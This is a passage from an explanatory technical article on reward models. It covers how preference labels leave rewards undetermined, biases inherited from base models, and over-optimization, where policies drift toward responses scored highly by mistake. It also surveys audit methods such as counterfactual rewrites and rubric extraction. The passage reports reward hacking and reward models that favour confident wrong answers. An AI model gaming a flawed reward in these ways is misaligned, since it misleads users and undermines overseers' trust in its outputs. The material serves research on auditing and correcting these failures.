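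They tested whether the choice of labels affects a trained policy by training Google's Gemma 4 12B on the same pairs with different labels. They repeated each run with five random seeds and counted refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts. One control used the labels from the earlier version of the form, and another used verdicts that Llama 3.3 70B gave directly as a judge. The judge tied on 22 pairs, so that comparison uses the remaining 443.

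| Labels used in training | Pairs | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Shared prompt description | 465 | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Earlier form | 465 | 43.81% | 84.73% |
| Shared prompt description | 443 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Earlier form | 443 | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| Direct judge | 443 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

Labels from the shared description led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than either control. The refusal rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than with the direct judge and 3.0 points lower than with the earlier form on 465 pairs, even though only 65 of the 465 labels differed between the two forms. Refusals of toxic prompts were about the same under all the labels, and slightly lower than before training.

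Fewer refusals do not show that the labels are correct, because the detector only searched for refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of each response and did not measure whether the answer was useful or safe. The pairs were also selected with the rule-based method, so the experiment is not a general comparison of rules and judges.

Lyu and Rahmani trained the policy by DPO, directly on the labels. Their study therefore doesn't test a scalar reward model.

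## Why correct labels do not determine what is rewarded

Auditors can confirm that every label in a dataset is correct and still not know what the trained reward model will reward. Suppose a scalar reward model uses only two features of a response, accuracy and length. In every labelled pair, the preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the rejected one. The judges care only about accuracy, and they cite nothing else in their rationales.

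The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, accuracy and length. A model that rewards only accuracy scores each preferred response 1 point above the rejected one, and so does a model that rewards only length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both models assign each label a probability of 73.1% and have a loss of 0.313. The two models disagree on a new pair, in which a short, accurate response (accuracy 1, length 0) competes with a long, inaccurate one (accuracy 0, length 3). The accuracy model gives the accurate response a 73.1% chance of being preferred, and the length model gives it a 4.7% chance.

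| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Probability of each label | Loss | Chance that the accurate response wins the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 4.7% |

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so more pairs like these can't determine how that sum is split between accuracy and length. Each step of plain gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. Suppose one model starts with a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0 on length, and a second starts with the reverse. When the weights add up to 1, the first model has 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on length, and the second has the reverse. Both fit the labels equally well, but the first gives the accurate response in the new pair a 55% chance of being preferred, while the second gives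 it 10%.

One pair of a different kind would help more than thousands of the same kind. If a judge chose the accurate response in the new pair, the loss on that label would be 0.313 for the accuracy model and 3.05 for the length model.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) first proved that even infinitely many comparisons leave a reward function partly undetermined, a property called *partial identifiability*.

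In the proof, an agent moves through a finite environment and earns a reward at each step. A judge compares whole sequences of steps and is more likely to pick the one with the higher total reward when the totals are further apart, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Infinitely many comparisons reveal the exact probability of each choice, but they do not determine the reward for each step. Reward can move from one step to another without changing these probabilities, as long as the total for every sequence changes by the same amount, and steps that the agent can never reach can have any reward.

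A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the options, so more sets of rewards fit that judge's labels than fit the labels of a judge who wavers over close calls. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Rewards of 3, 2.5 and 1 fit that order, and so do rewards of 3, 1.5 and 1. An even chance of getting A or C is worth 2 on average, which is worse than a certain B under the first set of rewards and better under the second. A judge who wavers also reveals how close the options are, information that clamping removed from the labels in Constitutional AI.

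Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter which reward function a developer gets if all the candidates lead to the same behavior. Comparisons from a judge whose choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model describes are enough to find the best policy, provided the agent stays in the same environment. If it moves to one where it reaches very different situations, the learned reward there "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning the algorithm's tendency to settle on one explanation when several fit the data equally well.

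No preference dataset comes close to covering all possible responses, so the reward for most of them depends on inductive bias, much of which comes from the language model that developers turn into the reward model. If a judge compared every possible pair of responses to a prompt many times, and the Bradley–Terry model held, the comparisons would determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them.

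### Values inherited from the base model

Developers call this starting point the *base model*. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of it remains after training on preference labels, using a scan that several of them had introduced the year before. The researcher asks a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary as the complete answer. This is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer, which a sample of answers might miss.

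The earlier work tested two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

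In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, four built from Gemma and six from Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored a list of words that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love".

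When asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect with plenty of overlap between the groups.

The difference was clearer among the top ten answers. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. The Llama models therefore leaned towards agency only relative to Gemma, as they still had more communion words than agency words.

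This comparison can't establish that the base model is the cause. The ten reward models came from several developers, who used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion.

Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair were trained on the same preference data, with the same settings and the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The data came from Skywork, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and from subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons.

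In the Skywork runs, the scan was repeated after every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four scans as each model moved towards the other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained until the end.

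With about 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, and the source of the data mattered little. But Alibaba's base model Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models also kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

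The same leanings appear in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to each token as an answer. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is than Gemma to produce the token, much like the implicit reward in DPO. The weight in front keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the result. For the smaller models, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

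Both reward models were trained on the same Skywork labels, so an auditor who read the labels would have written the same report for both and could not have predicted from them that one model would favor agency more than the other. It is less certain how much this matters for an assistant, because Christian and colleagues scored only short answers to one kind of question and did not train a policy on the rewards. They cite earlier searches for longer high-scoring answers that found similar patterns, but describe that evidence as preliminary.

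*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports another inherited preference, this time with full-length responses. The researchers collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them using reward models built on different base models. Each group of reward models with the same base model ranked answers from that base model, or from a close relative, higher than the other groups did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

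The base model can also affect how useful a reward model is for training a policy. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data with the same learning rate and number of passes. One started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the other from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which is derived from the same original Llama. They then used each reward model to train a policy that started from Tulu.

| Base model of the reward model | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average on nine tasks after training |
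|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 60.4 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before training. The reward model that was better at identifying correct responses on the benchmark barely improved that average, while the weaker one raised it by more than six points.

### How policy optimization finds the gaps

An error in the reward model's score for a response would do no harm if the policy never wrote that response. But policy optimization makes high-scoring responses more common, including any that score highly by mistake.

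*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a policy has three possible responses to a prompt. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score for something irrelevant. If the spurious scores are, for illustration, 0, 0 and 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest reward.

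If developers drew pairs at random from this policy, only about 4% would include the third response. A reward model could therefore predict most of the labels while overrating that response. Optimization with a KL penalty then multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

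| Strength of penalty ($\beta$) | Share of the rare response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2.0% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 85.8% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising. True quality initially improves because the policy shifts from the second response to the first, but it then falls as the policy shifts to the third. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

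The stock reassurances from over-trained Constitutional AI models are a real example. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no and explained why, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A comforting response may well be the better one when a user is in distress, but a reward model could learn from correct labels in such cases that comfort is good in general. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers had to see the policy's outputs first.

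*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave the first formulas for how over-optimization grows. Its researchers needed more judgements than they could easily collect from people, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model as the judge. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimized against those, and checked the results with the gold-standard model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold-standard score follows

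$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the trained reward model and the amount of data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is gone by $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the responses. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop over-optimization. Another possible remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that this slows over-optimization, but the improvement shrinks with each round.

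*Helping or Herding?* (2023) links over-optimization to the choice among reward models that fit the same labels. The study compared 25 reward models, some sharing a base model and others built on base models trained from different random starting points. Their scores tended to diverge on responses unlike those in the training data, especially when their base models differed. Each policy became closely tuned to the reward model that trained it, so the divergence tended to grow as policy training went on. The researchers conclude that the labels do not fully determine the reward for the new responses that training produces.

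The most recent result puts a limit on how much a given number of labels can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the improvement in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. The data limit the policy because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best response a judge has seen, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit from 3.9 to 5.4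 standard deviations.

Real reward models do generalize to responses nobody compared, so Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction experimentally. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained much smaller models on $M$ of its labels, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They generated up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt, chose the one that the small model scored highest, and recorded the highest score the judge gave at any number of responses. For the smallest model, growth with the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these results, while growth in direct proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. Growth with $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish.

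In the main version of this experiment, every label matched the judge's own scores, apart from exact ties. An auditor would have found no labels to correct, but the number of comparisons still limited what optimization could achieve. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the prediction with human judges or by training a policy.

A reward model can also learn something from the labels that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a judge's traits can reach a trained model through labels or scores alone, with no visible sign of them in the data.

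### What label audits still rule out

Wrong labels can do far more damage than the ambiguity in correct ones. As a control, Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped preferences. Two reward models built on Tulu and trained on the original labels scored 59.1 and 60.0 on RewardBench 2. One trained on flipped preferences, with the same base model, learning rate and number of passes, scored 6.1, well below the roughly 25 expected from guessing. The policy trained with it fell from 54.1 to 38.0 on the nine tasks, while the policies trained with the other two reached about 60. A label audit would catch a fault like this before training.

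Testing only the finished policy might not reveal flipped preference labels. Another reward model trained on flipped preferences scored 42.0 on the benchmark, and the policy's average rose to 56.4. A developer who saw only that average would have concluded that the policy had improved and had no reason to suspect the labels.

An audit can also rule out systematic bias in the judgements, such as the gender bias that reward models picked up in Gaebler and colleagues' test.

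Auditors can look for missing comparisons as well as wrong ones. In the example of accuracy and length, an auditor who recorded the length of each response would notice that the longer one always won, and could ask for pairs in which the shorter one is more accurate. Once judges had labelled enough of those pairs, a model that rewarded only length would fit the data badly. This works only for features that the auditor guesses are worth measuring.

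Finding that the labels are correct narrows the search for the fault. If judges consistently preferred concise, accurate answers but the policy still pads its responses, the developer can stop rereading labels and start testing the reward model.

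## Inspecting a trained scalar reward model

An auditor who can run the reward model can score a thousand variations on one response, which nobody can ask a past judge to compare. Policy optimization would use these same scores as its reward, so losing the judges' rationales, each of which is evidence about only one verdict, may matter less than it seems.

Auditors can use the model to score pairs of responses that differ in a single property, or search for a written rubric that reproduces the model's rankings. Both methods work on any scalar reward model the auditor can run. Developers can also build the reward from named components, but they usually have to make that choice before training.

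### Scoring pairs that differ in one property

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model favors long responses. The quick way is to average the rewards of the long responses in a dataset and subtract the average for the short ones. The answer can be badly wrong, because the long responses may also be more accurate or better written. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a property as the average change in reward when that property changes and everything else stays the same:

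$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big]$$

A dataset almost never contains the same response with and without the property being tested, so the auditor has a language model write the missing version. But language models change more than the instructions specify. Reber and colleagues showed this by testing whether a film review's reward depends on starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant, and vice versa. One review full of typos had a reward of −7.6, and its rewrite, which started with a consonant, got −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seemed to lower the reward by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

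Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to a vowel, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite also got −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the estimated effect of the vowel is 0, as it should be. For a response that starts out with the property, the estimate is

$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite that removes the property and the outer rewrite restores it. Averaged over many responses, this gives the right answer if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and if their influence on the reward doesn't depend on the property. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen a response and discard material to shorten one.

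For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages gave. They conclude that poor measurement may account for most of the well-known bias towards length. One model was designed to fix several biases in an earlier model, including length. It improved less on length than the averages indicated, and may have started to penalize complexity. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

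Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. For each of a set of grade-school math questions, they obtained a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model unaffected by length should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with or without padding. An older model did better with padding, but several newer ones did worse and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

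Fein and colleagues also tested hedging, by starting an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models tended to score the confident one higher. Training on such rewards pushes a policy toward sounding confident even when it is wrong.

Matched pairs can also help repair the model. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal states over the hedged answers and subtracted the average over the direct ones. The result is a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. Before the model computes a score from its internal state $h$, they remove the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

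$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer order, but it didn't work well for sycophancy or for preferences about particular language models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases are entangled with real signs of quality, so removing one direction may only redirect them. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related method that uses controlled rewrites to learn directions for attributes such as length and confidence, then selects which ones to correct for each new dataset.

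An auditor who tests many properties will find some effects by chance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40%. *Reward Auditor* (2025) covers ten kinds of perturbation and applies a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among its findings.

No correction can help with a property that the auditor never thought to test. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring every possible one-token response, but there are far too many longer responses to do the same for them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, the explainer, to propose properties. The explainer reads two responses and describes behaviors that might account for the difference in their rewards. Another language model then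 adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. *RewardExplainer* trains the explainer to favor descriptions that pass.

After this training, the explainer's descriptions correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred 82 to 92% of the time, but they passed both edits only 38 to 48% of the time. A description can evidently predict the preferred response without identifying what raised its score, perhaps because the behavior it describes tends to accompany something else the model rewards. Some failures may also come from the editing. He and colleagues rewrote each response only once, so an edit that removed a behavior but also tidied the prose could leave the reward unchanged.

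Researchers used 50 pairs to identify six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including one for assertive wording such as "should expect" instead of "can expect". They then trained the model further on pairs in which the worse response had the traits it favored. The model's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

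### Extracting a written rubric

Pair tests yield one finding per property. In March 2026, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, described how OpenAI tries to obtain a whole list of criteria at once. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric that leads a language model to the same verdicts as the reward model. It requires the reward model's scores, a set of response pairs and a language model to act as judge. Each round has four steps:

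1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge, a reasoning model that stays fixed throughout, applies each rubric to the pairs. The rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rubric writer towards rubrics that scored well. The rubric writer is the policy here, and agreement with the reward model is its reward.
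4. The prompt for the next round is rewritten to reflect what worked and what didn't.

The objective is

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{rm}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\; \mathrm{llm}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

Here rm is the reward model's probability that response 1 beats response 2, and llm is the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. The KL term measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the reward model's probability is 90%, the term is 0.04 when the judge's is 80%, 0.23 when it is 60%, and 1.76 when it is 10%. So a rubric loses little when the judge is slightly less certain than the reward model, and a lot when the judge confidently picks the other response.

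Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on the preferences of different groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. One of the top rubrics for A lists relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, names or steps second, and accuracy fourth. It calls the deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also notes a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and a possible penalty for declining to guess. The rubric for B lists giving the exact answer with few extras first and factual accuracy second. It penalizes falsely claiming to have done something, such as sending an email.

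Sodhi and colleagues warn that population A's preferences could steer a policy towards confidently producing what the user asked for while making more factual errors. They don't attribute the difference between the rubrics to the people alone, because the two groups also saw different prompts and responses.

An auditor might not have found this trade-off in written rationales. Someone who chooses a working script with a small mistake over a vague but faultless explanation would probably mention the script, but wouldn't need to write that small mistakes are acceptable. The trade-off is easier to see across many choices than in one.

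Another experiment used a reward model for web pages, trained on people's comparisons of how pages looked. The extracted rubric gives most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. The labels may all have been correct, since the raters were judging aesthetics. Using the score as a measure of overall quality would be a mistake, and Sodhi and colleagues recommend a separate reward for functionality.

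Sodhi and colleagues also trained rubrics for population A directly on the users' own choices. These rubrics reached about 64% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. They think the reward model gives a cleaner signal because it smooths over noise in people's choices. This doesn't necessarily mean that the rubrics trained on its labels describe the users better. Elsewhere in the study, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, and by that measure these rubrics have an advantage.

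At 76% agreement, the judge still disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four, compared with one in two if it were guessing. The rubric doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from a missing criterion, a judge that misapplied the rubric, or two responses that were nearly tied.

Even where the verdicts match, the rubric is only a hypothesis about the reward model, because different rubrics can produce the same verdicts. The search also affects the rubric's form. Early rubrics for population B had elaborate rules that capped a response's total score for particular faults. Later ones assigned weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. The reward model was the same throughout, so an auditor shouldn't treat the 20% as a measurement of how much accuracy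 affected its scores.

Pair tests can check such a hypothesis. For the rubric from population A, an auditor could add small errors to answers that contain code or lists and measure how much the reward falls. Sodhi and colleagues don't report such a test. They acknowledge that a single rubric may be too coarse for varied tasks and that editing a criterion might not change the behavior of a policy trained with the edited rubric.

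### What written criteria leave out

A better rubric might not remove all the disagreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, the October 2026 study that found invented facts in its legal data, also measured how much of people's preferences can be put into words. It covers 42 tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. The tasks are to predict real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or whether readers upvoted a story.

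The researchers compared three kinds of predictor. One used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change breaks a test. Another added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The full model also learned from the text itself, much as a scalar reward model does. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

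$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories from Reddit, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured 57%. The gaps were largest in fiction and peer review, at 34 to 39% of the predictable preference. They reached 26% on some mathematics tasks and 28% on some coding tasks. Humor was easier to put into words than the researchers expected, and written criteria captured about 85% of the preference behind upvotes for jokes.

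The gap might be due to too few or badly written criteria. For the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with a projected ceiling of 0.668. Across the tasks, better wording added at most 0.05 and a better judge at most 0.031. Part of the gap may also come from the full model picking up on features that predict upvotes but have nothing to do with quality. Correcting for these features reduced its AUC on the stories from 0.79 towards a projected 0.73, which would halve the gap.

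Two annotators tried to name what the criteria missed. For each task, they compared 50 texts that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria with texts where the gap was small. In 62% of cases, they pointed to something in the text, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they pointed to how the text compared with others of its kind, usually its novelty. They could spot and name these qualities but often couldn't define them further. A rubric can include the word "novel", but a judge that hasn't read thousands of similar stories may not know which ones are novel. The researchers don't go as far as claiming that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people share but can't put into words.

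These results weaken the case for written reasons. If people can't fully explain their choices, their written reasons were always incomplete, and a scalar model trained on the verdicts can learn some of what those reasons leave out. When the full model and the criteria disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgement, which is relevant to reward models because they combine many judges' preferences.

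However, a scalar reward doesn't show whether the unwritten part is a preference for originality or a quirk of the dataset. The researchers had to look for irrelevant features and correct for them before they could interpret the gap, and an auditor of a reward model would have to do the same.

### Building the reward from named parts

Developers can make the reward easier to inspect by computing it from separate, named scores. The motivating example in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is a reward that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Anyone who saw that breakdown would suspect a bias towards long responses and could change the weights.

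Their model, ArmoRM, which later researchers used to re-score UltraFeedback, has 19 such scores. The developers started with an ordinary scalar reward model, froze it, and added 19 outputs known as *heads*. They fitted each head to ratings of a particular quality, drawn from eight datasets. A small network called the *gate* then reads the prompt and decides how much each head counts. On a prompt likely to elicit something dangerous, safety should count for more than it does on a math problem. The reward is

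$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the score from head $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most heads gave higher scores to wordier responses, so the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They chose the multiples $\lambda_i$ so that, across UltraFeedback, the adjusted scores had no correlation with verbosity. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model it was built from, so the named parts didn't come at the cost of accuracy.

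An auditor can recompute any ArmoRM reward from its parts, but the parts may be hard to interpret. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model's documentation by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asks for synonyms for "beautiful". The largest weight, 0.199, belongs to the head for code complexity, although neither the question nor the answer contains code. Verbosity has the second-largest weight in magnitude, −0.109, which is negative because of the subtraction, and instruction-following is third at 0.079. The developers trained the gate only to predict which response wins, so it can give weight to any head whose score helps with that prediction, whatever the head is called.

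The weights also change from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, warns that no single direction in the model's internal space represents ArmoRM's reward. An auditor who has examined the weights on math problems can't assume the same weights apply to medical advice.

An independent audit in 2026 tested whether the heads measure what their names suggest. It first checked how often each head scored the preferred response higher in 800 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. It then built pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The responses in each pair differed by at least two points on one quality and by no more than one point on each of the others.

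| Head | Agreement with Anthropic's labels | Agreement on pairs that differ mainly in the named quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The heads may be named correctly despite the low figures for Anthropic's labels, because some of those judges were choosing the less harmful response, which can easily be the less helpful one. The targeted pairs are a better test, and they suggest that the verbosity head measures verbosity and that the complexity head probably measures complexity, although the complexity result comes from only 35 pairs. The other three heads did better than chance but were wrong about a third of the time. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 on Anthropic's data, so an auditor who had one score would learn little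 from the other.

The targeted pairs were a fairly easy test, because the developers had fitted the five heads to ratings from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset that covers the same five qualities. A more serious problem is that the audit also reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", none of which are among the 19 names in ArmoRM's documentation. Its findings about heads outside the table are therefore unreliable, and even the results for the five in the table depend on whether the audit matched those names to the right outputs.

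Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticize ArmoRM for overlapping concepts, uneven ratings across its datasets, and the lack of any evaluation of individual concepts. Their alternative is a *concept-bottleneck* reward model, which has to predict a set of named concepts and compute the reward only from those:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

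The ten concepts $c_k$ include truthfulness, safety and readability, and the weights $w_k$ depend on the prompt. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses from UltraFeedback on every concept, and the model trains on these comparisons and the overall preferences at the same time. It also estimates how uncertain it is about each concept, which helps developers choose the most informative labels to collect next. In the experiments, choosing labels this way improved concept accuracy faster than random selection did, with about the same accuracy on overall preferences.

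Concept accuracy is measured against GPT-4o's judgements, so a high figure shows that the model has learned what GPT-4o labels readable or safe, and people may disagree with those labels. Laguna and colleagues also found that the results depended on which language model was used to represent the text. With models that had probably been trained on UltraFeedback, the concepts were strongly correlated and the concept labels brought no improvement. They warn that information about the dataset may have leaked into those representations.

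The bottleneck computes the whole reward from ten numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that each number measures only the quality it is named for. Training adjusts the readability score both to match GPT-4o's labels and to predict the winner, so the score could also come to reflect length if longer responses tend to win. To test for this, an auditor would have to go back to controlled pairs and check whether the readability score changes when a rewrite makes a response longer but no easier to read.

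## Choosing a reward model that writes a critique

A concept-bottleneck model reduces each response to ten named numbers but gives no reason for any of them. A generative reward model writes its reasons down, but policy optimization still needs a number, and the main designs get it from the text in four ways:

1. A trained layer reads the critique and returns a score.
2. The score is the probability of a verdict, such as "Yes", after the critique.
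3. A program copies a score or verdict out of the text.
4. A fixed formula combines the judge's answers to separate questions.

This step affects how much of the reward an auditor can recompute from a saved critique. All four designs can score the two messages to the friend who lost his job. Response A offers sympathy and coffee in about 60 words, while response B says in fewer than 50 that everything happens for a reason. The scores below are illustrative.

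### A numerical head that reads the critique

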